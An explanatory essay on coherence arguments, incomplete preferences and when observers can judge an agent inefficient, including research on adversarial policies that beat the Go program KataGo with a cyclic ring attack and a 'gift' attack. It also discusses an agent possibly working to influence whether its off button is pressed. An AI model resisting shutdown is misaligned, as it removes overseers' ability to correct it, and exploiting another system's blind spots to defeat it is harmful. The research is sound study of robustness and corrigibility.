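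Nate Soares of MIRI disagreed about how much this matters, and wrote up his debate with Wentworth as a stylised dialogue. Wentworth said the dialogue didn't misrepresent his views in any important way. Soares argued that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. There is no reason for a market of Alice and Bob to have preferences about totals, but it may well have preferences about who owns what. If so, peppers for Alice and peppers for Bob are different outcomes, and the contradiction disappears.

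Wentworth answered that the market would still pass up certain gains. Suppose it receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms, so Alice vetoes it. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms, so Bob vetoes it. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have had as many mushrooms as before. So the market has weak efficiency but not strong efficiency, and Wentworth concluded that a collection of agents is not in general an agent.

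Soares thought that competent traders would accept both offers. Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them a pepper richer. Wentworth objected that no one can work out the right payment from the traders' utility functions. Doubling every number in Alice's function leaves her choices unchanged, so her utilities and Bob's have no common scale and can't be added up. Soares agreed, and said that the traders would also need a shared idea of what is fair. One candidate gives each trader a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals, and the result doesn't depend on the scale of either function.

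The solution also requires that Alice and Bob can trade privately at a price other than the market price. Soares expected them to fight for a way to do this, and gave a case in which they wouldn't need one. In that case, the market will receive one of two offers with equal probability. Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1 in the first offer, and the second is the same with the gain and loss swapped. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499,999.50.

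By the end, Soares conceded that the absence of money pumps isn't enough to imply a utility function, and that he had sometimes used the phrase loosely to mean a larger set of conditions. He also accepted that many existing optimisers are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth accepted that clever traders who want resources would find ways to take the gains he had described, but pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus, which also compete for the body's energy, won't negotiate side payments. He still thought that weak efficiency probably describes most humans better than a utility function does.

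An observer who calls Alice and Bob inefficient has to name a better option, such as accepting both offers and then sharing the peppers. That option is available only if Bob can trust Alice to share, and it is a certain gain only if both offers are certain to come. If Alice gives up her pepper and the second offer never arrives, Bob gains at her expense. In the taxi loop, by contrast, the traveller can avoid the loss by staying at home, without knowing what anyone will offer her next.

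### Would a capable agent look coherent?

Yudkowsky used money pumps to argue that highly optimised agents will look to us as if they maximise expected utility. He began with the claim that breaking the rules of probability or decision theory leads to losses like the taxi loop, where the agent does worse by its own standards than it would under some obvious alternative.

He then argued that optimisation tends to remove such behaviour. The traveller may notice that she keeps wasting $150, her employer may notice it on her expenses, or a rival who stays in Berkeley may outcompete her. They can do this without knowing any theorem, as long as they see the loss and have an easy way to stop it.

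Perfect consistency takes more computation than any bounded agent has, so some inconsistency will remain. Arbital gives the example of an agent asked how likely a mathematical claim A is, and later how likely it is that A and a second claim B are both true. The second answer should never be higher. But if B is a useful step towards proving A, hearing of B may make the agent more confident in A, so it might say 40 per cent for A and later 60 per cent for A and B together. A human who reads both answers can see the inconsistency, but Yudkowsky claims that humans won't be able to predict a large one beforehand, because the agent would need little computation to find and fix any that is simple enough for us to predict.

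This is close to saying that such an agent is efficient relative to us. It takes one more step to conclude that we should therefore reason about the agent as if it were coherent. Yudkowsky called this a final implicit step, and said that he hadn't yet seen a relevant case where it fails but that one might exist. He listed several other loopholes himself:

- Some inconsistencies may do no harm, so that fixing them isn't worth even a little computing power.
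- The process that produces an agent may overlook one particular kind of inconsistency, and the agent may tolerate it too.
- Some unusual designs for a mind may escape the argument altogether.
- There may be something better than probability theory and decision theory that humans haven't discovered.
- A system could become powerful through huge amounts of computing power applied to fixed algorithms, without anyone optimising it further or letting it modify itself.

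An agent's preferences can be inconsistent without causing any loss. The delivery robot might prefer the red charging bay to the blue one, the blue to the green, and the green to the red, but never travel any extra distance to reach the one it prefers. The dispatcher could predict its choice between any two bays, including the inconsistency. But she couldn't name a choice that would get the parcels delivered over a shorter distance, so the robot would still be efficient relative to her.

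The strength of the pressure towards coherence is an open question. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, says it could act through the agent's own efforts to reform, through the people or processes that build the agent, and through competition. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, as she also notes, so the pressure hasn't been strong enough to make us coherent.

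### Any behaviour fits some goal

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion that an agent maximises some utility function rules out no behaviour. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the world in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be constructed for any behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses the objection to two premises, that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is directed at a goal.

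We can use the recipe to excuse the traveller too, since she may just like riding in a circle. People fly to Paris and home again every week, and the airline hasn't money-pumped them, because they wanted a weekend in Paris followed by a return home.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the obvious remedy of allowing preferences only over states of the world at a moment, not over whole histories. The taxi loop is then a mistake again, but the remedy also forbids some reasonable goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no snapshot of the world at a single moment shows whether she succeeded. The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because she is older and remembers the ride. If such details can matter to her, no sequence of choices proves her inconsistent. Ngo added that an agent indifferent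 between all outcomes is consistent whatever it does, and that a strange enough set of beliefs can justify any finite series of actions. He concluded that formal coherence is a poor guide to behaviour in the real world, and preferred to speak of goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

Wei Dai proposed to repair the argument by treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process in our world is likely to care about the difference. Nothing is likely to care whether a creature twitches in one random pattern or another, so both patterns count as one outcome, and no utility function can favour the pattern that happened to occur. But plenty of processes care that the traveller's loop leaves her in the same city with $150 less. The repair doesn't deal with the agent that is indifferent to everything. And as Shah had already argued, once the case depends on facts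 about which goals are likely to occur in practice, those facts provide most of its support, and the theorems add little.

*Consequentialists*, an essay on Yudkowsky's idea of an agent, proposes a fix that depends on the observer. It weights utility functions by simplicity and asks how well a simple one helps someone with a given amount of computation predict a thing's behavior. Treating a dog as an agent helps us predict that it will bark at the postman, but treating a rock as an agent that wants to do what rocks do doesn't help us predict anything new. We can put a hundred-dollar bill on a rock and take it away, and the rock will neither use it nor resist. The essay also doubts that adversaries explain why real agents are coherent, since animals mostly didn't evolve among others who would exploit inconsistent preferences. A hunting animal that wastes fewer movements has more energy left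 to chase prey, so on this account the gains an agent passes up matter more than the losses others can extract.

Grace argues from the agent's internal mechanisms. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for something no better than the $5 membership. If the mechanisms that produced these purchases in fact favour a good membership and a low price, the program has a reason to change its behaviour and probably will, even though one could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple are content, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look alike, but we expect the second one to move eventually.

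Requiring the observer to name a better option doesn't refute Shah. If the twitching creature wants exactly the twitches it makes, no one can name a better twitch, and it is efficient relative to everybody. But the goal in Shah's recipe can be written down only after the creature has moved, so no one can use it to name any option in advance. An observer commits herself if she says beforehand that a traveller wants to live in a city she likes and keep her money. The observer can then look at the taxi fares, recommend staying in Berkeley, and find out whether the traveller agrees once somebody explains that she is going in a circle. If the traveller says that she enjoys the ride, the observer attributed the wrong goal, and the traveller missed no gain.

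### Agents that leave some options unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, attacked the mathematics behind Yudkowsky's argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety often cite theorems to show that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available plan. Thornley checked these theorems and found that none of them establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such plans. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern such plans, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

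Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that few people had claimed every powerful AI must obey the axioms exactly. A system could break them in one minor matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that no theorem establishes even the weak claim that an agent that violates the axioms would do worse by its own standards in at least one situation.

Thornley's case rests on completeness. Suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make you prefer that pot. But for many people, the extra dollar wouldn't create a preference for the egg. Thornley calls this insensitivity a preferential gap, and an agent that has one can't be maximising expected utility.

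Agents with gaps can be money-pumped. Suppose you start with the egg and a dollar. You swap them for the album, which you don't think is worse, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which you don't think is worse than the album. You have lost a dollar, though your preferences didn't require either swap. Thornley recommends a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, you would refuse the egg alone because you had already given up the egg and the dollar. The policy blocks every pump of this kind, and if you know what offers are coming and can plan ahead, it never requires you to act against a preference.

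The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger pump, meant to force an agent with gaps to lose. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has given up. Thornley replies that advanced AI systems needn't follow that principle. But Thornley's policy does make an agent harder to predict. Two people who hold the album may respond differently to the offer of an egg, because one of them used to own an egg and a dollar. An observer who doesn't know their history can't tell which will accept.

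Wentworth, meanwhile, had changed sides. Soares had persuaded him that his pizza committee was leaving gains on the table, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. In their example, John and David must agree on a pizza, and each can veto a change. Their utilities are:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
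| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. David would gain 2 and John would lose 1 from the first change, and the reverse is true of the second. If each drops his veto and the two changes happen equally often, both gain overall.

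The changes may not be equally common. Suppose they expect 10 chances to move from mushroom to anchovy and 30 to move from anchovy to pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, David expects 10 × 2 − 30 × 1 = −10, so he won't sign. They can solve this by drawing lots before trading starts, with only a one-in-three chance that David gives up his veto. Each then expects to gain 10. After the draw, the pair either ranks these toppings completely or still has a gap that gives them reason to draw up another contract. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only complete preferences, or preferences that behave like them, are stable.

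They acknowledged several weak points. John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless someone else designed them. They may disagree about which offers are likely, and bargaining may break down. Contracts also cost money to write, and people who haggle have reason to hide how much they want something. Thornley objects that the whole argument assumes the veto rule, under which an agent swaps only for something it definitely prefers to what it has. An agent following that rule passes up certain gains, but an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow a different rule.

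Petersen (2023) worked out such a rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent looks ahead at all the plans open to it, rules out any that is worse than another, and also avoids plans that were worse than some alternative at an earlier stage. It may choose freely among the rest. Suppose you have the egg, and you know that you can swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Keeping the egg is worse than ending with the egg and a dollar, so you rule it out and make the first swap. You may then stop at the album or make the second swap. Under the veto rule, you would keep the egg. Petersen proved that agents following his rule neither accept sure losses nor forgo sure gains, even when chance events affect the outcome.

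If he is right, an agent can have strong efficiency and still have no utility function. Soares thought strong efficiency would guarantee a utility function, but it would do so only for agents that judge each trade by itself or that complete their preferences to avoid having to plan.

Wentworth wasn't convinced that the preferences remain incomplete in any useful sense. He argued that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves exactly as if it had complete preferences that favoured that plan. Petersen's example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but at the start it was free to go either way. Petersen thinks this initial freedom is what matters, while Wentworth focuses on the behaviour afterwards. Petersen also considered agents that discover new choices along the way. If the new choices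 contain no new outcomes, the agent stays free to pick arbitrarily among the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. If they do contain new outcomes, the agent may have to favour one of two outcomes it can't compare, but some gaps in its preferences always remain. He didn't cover cases that combine such discoveries with chance events.

The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. An agent with a gap between running and being shut down wouldn't accept even a small loss to influence which happens. Wentworth fears that an agent following Petersen's rule would choose at the outset between a plan in which someone presses the off button and one in which nobody does, and would then work to bring about the outcome it chose.

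Economists have looked for incomplete preferences in data. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility, so that two options can be impossible to compare, and applies the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. It shows that an observer who sees only how many people chose each option can sometimes reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. The test needs an instrumental variable, roughly a factor unrelated to people's tastes. If everyone ranked every option, such a factor shouldn't change how many people choose each one.

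Gaps don't excuse every missed gain, though. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. You don't see how the coin lands. However it landed, you would have no preference between the boxes' contents, because an extra dollar isn't enough to make you prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. Some philosophers infer that you may take either box. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that you must prefer the left one, because it offers the same chances of the egg and the album, plus a dollar either way. Over a thousand rounds, someone who always took the right-hand box would collect about as many eggs and albums as someone who always took the left, but $1,000 less. An observer could tell him this before the first toss without knowing which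 item he would rather have.

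## Missed gains when the agent is smarter than the observer

Anyone who can count dollars can advise the man who always takes the right-hand box, but it is harder to advise an agent that plans better than you do. If you think it missed a gain, you may instead have misjudged the options.

### How to read a move that looks bad

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital gives rules for this situation. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Suppose someone claims that a very capable machine of this kind would follow plan X, which you expect to yield M paperclips. You can think of a plan Y that you expect to yield N paperclips, and N is larger than M. Yudkowsky would have you strongly predict that one of these is true:

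- (1) The machine will not follow X.
- (2a) It will follow X, and Y has a flaw that you didn't see.
- (2b) It will follow X, and X will yield more than you expected.

The rules don't imply that the machine will do Y, since it may know of a third plan that is better than both. In practice, Yudkowsky recommends answering that the machine wouldn't do X, because Y would produce more paperclips. Someone who dwells on (2a) and (2b) can easily start inventing reasons why X might be brilliant in some hidden way, even though nobody had a good reason to suggest X.

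If Anyone Builds It applies the same reasoning to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a supposedly brilliant machine tries to destroy life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it. Many viewers can think of a surer method, so they should doubt that a brilliant machine with that goal would choose this one. The website reports that when OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o was asked in December 2024 whether Ultron had more effective options, it promptly listed several, including an engineered virus.

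Yudkowsky thinks that when a modern chess program makes a strange move, most people should conclude that the program is about to do very well or that the move they expected was worse than they thought.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for an international grandmaster with hours to think. He didn't believe chess programs were so strong that every apparent mistake must be secretly clever, so if such a player claims to have found a better move, we shouldn't dismiss her as we would a stranger with a secret formula for share prices. A grandmaster who glances at the board for only ten seconds should probably still defer to the program.

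An agent only somewhat better than you doesn't deserve this much deference. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, a moderately stronger chess player will usually beat you but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognize. To justify this deference, the gap has to be so large that a bad-looking move makes you doubt your own analysis. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is that far ahead of most people and could beat them even if he started without a rook. But he is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a stronger chess program.

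You can't tell from results alone whether the gap in ability is large enough. An opponent might beat you in nineteen games out of twenty and still leave a piece undefended in most of them, as long as you do so more often.

### When the agent may want something else

Yudkowsky's rules take the agent's goal as given. Without that assumption, another explanation for X is that the machine doesn't want paperclips, or wants something else as well. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again. How seriously to take the other goal depends on how likely it was beforehand and on how often the observer misjudges.

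Suppose a club player is watching a program on a chess website. Nearly all the site's programs play to win, which we can call goal U. A few try to keep the game close so that beginners enjoy themselves, which we can call goal V. The player gives U a probability of 0.95 and V a probability of 0.05. On any given move, he may see an apparent missed gain, meaning that he thinks the program had a much stronger move. The following figures are purely illustrative:

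- Under U, this happens with probability 0.04 because he has misjudged the position, and with probability 0.001 because the program has slipped.
- Under V, it happens with probability 0.5, because the program often avoids strong moves on purpose.

To compare the explanations after one such event, we multiply each of these probabilities by the prior probability of the goal and divide by the total, 0.06395.

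| Explanation | Prior × probability of the event | Probability after one event |
|---|---|---|
| It plays to win, and the observer misjudged | 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038 | 59% |
| It plays to win, and it slipped | 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 | 1.5% |
| It wants a close game | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 39% |

One strange move raises the probability of V from 5 to 39 per cent, but the most likely explanation is still that the player misjudged. A slip is by far the least likely explanation, though it may be the first to come to mind.

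If the next move also looks like a missed win, and the two events are independent once we know the goal, V becomes more probable than U. The weight of V is now 0.05 × 0.5² = 0.0125, and the weight of U is 0.95 × 0.041² ≈ 0.0016, so V has a probability of about 89 per cent.

In practice, an observer's misjudgements are correlated. If the player misjudged the first move because he doesn't understand slow attacks, he will probably misjudge the second for the same reason. Suppose that after one misjudgement, his chance of misjudging the next move is 0.5 instead of 0.04. A second strange move is then about as likely under U as under V, so the probability of V rises only from 39 to 40 per cent. If the chance is 0.2, the probability of V rises to 62 per cent. He would learn more from a strange move in a different kind of position, or from asking a friend with different weaknesses.

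The observer also has to count the moves that looked fine. About 96 per cent of moves look fine under U, but only half do under V. If two independent strange moves occur among ten moves, rather than in a row, the probability of V falls to about 4 per cent, slightly below its starting value. An observer who remembers only the strange moves can therefore convince himself that almost any strong agent has a hidden goal, if he watches it long enough.

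### What would prove the observer right

Under the rules, anyone who believes an agent is efficient can easily answer every criticism by saying that the observer who points to a better option may have misjudged it. If believers accept no other explanation, nothing could refute their belief.

An observer can still refute the claim that an agent is efficient relative to them by naming an error beforehand and having the outcome confirm it. Suppose the club player tells a friend, "If I attack on the left, the program will ignore it and lose its queen." He then plays the attack and wins the queen and the game. He can't have overlooked a hidden strength in the program's moves, because they lost. He should also go back to the position where the program ignored the attack and show that the reply he had in mind would have saved the program. One win could be luck, so he needs to repeat it, preferably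 in positions he didn't choose after seeing how they would end.

This doesn't rule out goal V, since a program designed to keep the game close might also give away its queen. The observer therefore needs separate evidence about the goal, such as a statement from the program's developers. Board games are unusually good for such tests because the rules define winning and anyone can replay a position with a different move. In most of life, we see only what followed from the option the agent took. If a government decided against building a railway twenty years ago, for example, we can't observe what would have happened if it had built one.

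### Does being smarter make an agent efficient?

The short proof mentioned earlier, from a commenter on the Arbital article, is meant to show that no such test could succeed against a superintelligence. The commenter argues that if the AI corrects every bias it knows about and predicts its own errors better than humans do, no error that a human could predict will remain.

Being better at predicting errors does not mean that an agent can predict this one too. A doctor is much better than a patient's mother at diagnosing illnesses, but if the mother's brother had a rare illness, she may recognise it when the doctor misses it.

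For example, suppose an AI is prone to 1,000 kinds of error, of which it can find 990 and a human observer can find 50. If the 50 are a random selection, the chance that they include at least one of the ten that the AI misses is about 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. If many people with different knowledge look, at least one of them will almost certainly find an error that the AI misses.

The selection probably isn't random, because an error that is easy for a human to find is likely to be easy for the AI too. That makes the chance lower than 40 per cent. But to make it zero, we would have to assume that the AI can find every error that any human can find, which is nearly the conclusion the commenter wanted to prove.

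### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Researchers have used the board game Go to test whether an agent that is smarter than an observer is also efficient relative to that observer. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the most promising moves. The usual measure of search is the number of visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

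Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's internal numbers. In the games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

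The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search, though it was trained with only 0.13 per cent as much computing power as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2 per cent of them. Someone who knew the trick could predict that this estimate would be far too high, so KataGo was epistemically as well as instrumentally inefficient relative to them.

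Wang and colleagues stopped this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing couldn't affect the result. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary places a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds and captures the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it usually doesn't detect the danger until it's too late.

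This cyclic attack won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, each at the last point where it could still have won. When they gave it a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

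The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. So knowing how strong two players are is not enough to tell whether one is efficient relative to the other.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine knew in advance what mistake the programs would make, and they made it repeatedly.

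Misjudging the position explains KataGo's losses to the adversary better than a different goal does. KataGo's training rewarded winning, and in these games its network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture.

An observer who knows about the blind spot should change the numbers in the earlier calculation. If a program that plays to win slips with probability 0.8 instead of 0.001 in positions with a ring of stones, and the other figures stay the same, there are three possible explanations for a move that looks bad. The probability is about 92 per cent for a slip, 5 per cent for a misjudgement by the observer, and 3 per cent for goal V. The observer should still defer to the program in most other positions.

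### Attempts to repair the programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its practice games in positions with rings of stones. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against an improved network from May 2023, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games with a variation on the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own method of practising from selected positions, which by then had continued for much longer. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third was a different type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and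 this seemed a plausible reason for missing a large ring. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

The table gives some of the results from Tseng and colleagues, along with the original attack for comparison.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
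| Selected positions, to December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Selected positions, to December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Selected positions, to May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Final adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

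Both kinds of extra training worked well against attacks the program had already faced. They also made new attacks harder to find, and the separately trained attack in the table won only 4 per cent of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. But each defended program still lost most of its games to some new adversary, at least with moderate search. Training the new attacks on KataGo's networks took between 5 and 26 per cent of the computing power used to train the networks themselves. The transformer program had received relatively little training, and its attacker's total training was more than four times as long.

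In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones. It apparently expects to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, includes a game that Pelrine won against the December 2023 network when it had only one visit per move. It says the attack needs more precision against deeper search and is hard for people to learn.

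In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, a KataGo developer offered an explanation for both weaknesses. Rings vary in size, in what they enclose and in how many empty points surround each group, so there are an enormous number of cases. They rarely arise when the program plays itself, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. The gift attack exploits a usually harmless shape. The rule against repetition almost never matters, and the developer found that changing it didn't change the network's predictions in these positions.

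This makes it less surprising that a program as strong as KataGo has such a simple weakness. The argument for expecting capable agents to look coherent relied on optimisation to remove visible errors. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* argues that powerful agents will have come under strong and general optimisation pressure, though one commenter doubted that most of them will. KataGo was under strong pressure, but the pressure came from games against itself, and an opponent with the same weakness won't exploit it.

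Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that resembles efficiency relative to an observer. They call a system human-robust in a given environment if a person of ordinary skill couldn't consistently and deliberately do substantially better by taking over some of its decisions. The person gets no hindsight, but an all-knowing referee chooses when she takes over. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, because an amateur can almost always defend against the attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring or keeping the gift.

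The referee makes the standard harder to meet than Yudkowsky's. An amateur who has never heard of the cyclic attack might disagree with KataGo hundreds of times and be wrong nearly every time. If she overruled it each time, it would play much worse. She could save the ring if someone told her when to step in, but she can't tell when herself, so KataGo may still be efficient relative to her by Yudkowsky's standard. Once she has read about the attack, KataGo is no longer efficient relative to her. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before them, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019.

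According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training to fix particular blind spots and misjudgements was still going on in 2025. KataGo's training site says the main project began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and that the training was going well by mid-September. The new networks are stronger, but their ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so a high rating doesn't show that a network can resist an opponent trained to exploit it. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to the cyclic attack, though it was smaller and had much less training. They also mention a program that combines transformer and convolutional designs. It did better than a purely convolutional one on a set of ring positions but still misplayed some of them.

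### How much depends on efficiency?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's article that little depends on whether an AI is efficient. He took epistemic efficiency to mean roughly being smarter than someone in every way, and noted that people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways. He argued that when a system becomes smarter than humans in every way, neither its economic value nor the difficulty of making it safe changes abruptly. He thought the only thing that changes at that point is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. He concluded that this kind of superintelligence is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none.

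Christiano also thought that assuming efficiency can make the safety problem look easier than it is. He was often willing to assume, as a first step, that an AI is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate, and he traced many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to this. An AI that understands people at least as well as a graduate won't misread an instruction in a way that any graduate would have foreseen. Without that assumption, designers also have to deal with such misreadings.

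Yudkowsky replied that enough cognitive power would very plausibly produce efficiency, and that market prices and game-playing programs are familiar precedents. The concept also helps distinguish superintelligences from corporations, and it gives a short answer to people who claim that a very capable AI will pursue its goal by a worse method than one a human can think of. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. But he insisted that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain is not a relevant concern, because it couldn't play superhuman chess.

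The Go experiments count against that last claim, at least if we read the definition strictly. KataGo plays superhuman Go, yet it repeatedly makes an error that a well-informed amateur can predict. An opponent who wants to win has no reason to play normally, so it is a weak defense to say that KataGo is efficient in games against opponents who do. Christiano's point still holds, since KataGo can beat every professional in the world without being efficient relative to people who know about the ring.

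Yudkowsky's short answer also holds, because it requires much less than efficiency. When someone claims that an AI will follow plan X and we reply that Y is better, we only need to assume that the AI would think of Y and judge it correctly. How safe that assumption is depends on Y. For example, a viewer who rejects Ultron's scheme assumes that Ultron would think of a virus, which seems safe because GPT-4o suggested one as soon as someone asked.

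## Missed gains when the observer is smarter than the agent

A chess teacher watching a six-year-old can find a better move on many of her turns, and he often knows which mistake she will make, such as chasing a pawn and leaving her queen undefended. The child is inefficient relative to him on any reading of the definition, but he has no doubt that she is trying to win. People are just as confident that a dog digging in the wrong flower bed wants its bone. Even infants seem to infer goals from failed actions. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which 18-month-olds offered to help adults whose plans had failed.

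### How much failure is too much?

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak gave one answer in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986). To have a given set of desires, an agent must do some, but not necessarily all, of what they call for, given its beliefs. An agent that did none of it would not have those desires. An ideal agent would do all of it, but no brain has time to work all of that out.

He set no percentage. The condition is vague in borderline cases, and how much a failure counts depends on how hard the task is for that kind of creature. If the child overlooks an attack that takes four moves to unfold, the teacher will still think she wants to win, but if she keeps ignoring a queen she could simply take, he will start to doubt it. This works well for children because we know roughly what they find hard, but less well for unfamiliar machines. For example, KataGo, the Go program with the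 blind spot for rings of stones, fails at something that novices find easy.

An observer also needs a baseline for what counts as "some." Suppose a chess position typically has thirty legal moves, of which three are good. A program that moves at random will play a good move one time in ten, so it does some of what a desire to win calls for, even though it has no such desire.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives a baseline for attributing goals. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from the laws of physics or from how its parts are designed to work. For Dennett, a thing has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably. By this standard, an agent misses too many gains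 to be attributed a goal when doing so no longer helps predict what it will do.

In the chess example, an observer who thinks a player wants to win will expect one of the three good moves. If the child plays a good move 70 per cent of the time, the observer is right seven times as often as someone who picks three legal moves at random. With the random program, the observer is right 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than picking at random. If a player chose good moves only 1 per cent of the time, the observer would predict better by assuming that the player wants to lose.

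Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, also treats goal attribution as a compact way to predict behavior. In her view, an occasional failure, such as a footballer's own goal, doesn't invalidate the attribution. One of her examples is a gas in two chambers, with a hidden gatekeeper who lets molecules pass only to the left. An onlooker can predict the gas quite well by attributing to it the goal of shrinking. If the gatekeeper is absent on weekends, the onlooker needs a more complicated description.

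Dennett's stance assumes that the agent is rational, so it has trouble explaining the agent's mistakes. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that people attribute mistakes to each other all the time. Dennett discussed a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and gives 11 cents change instead of 13. The boy may have subtracted wrongly, confused two coins or forgotten the price. Dennett thought there might be no fact about exactly which false belief the boy held. To explain the slip, we have to ask how the boy's arithmetic works. But we can still say with confidence that he was trying to sell lemonade and give the right change.

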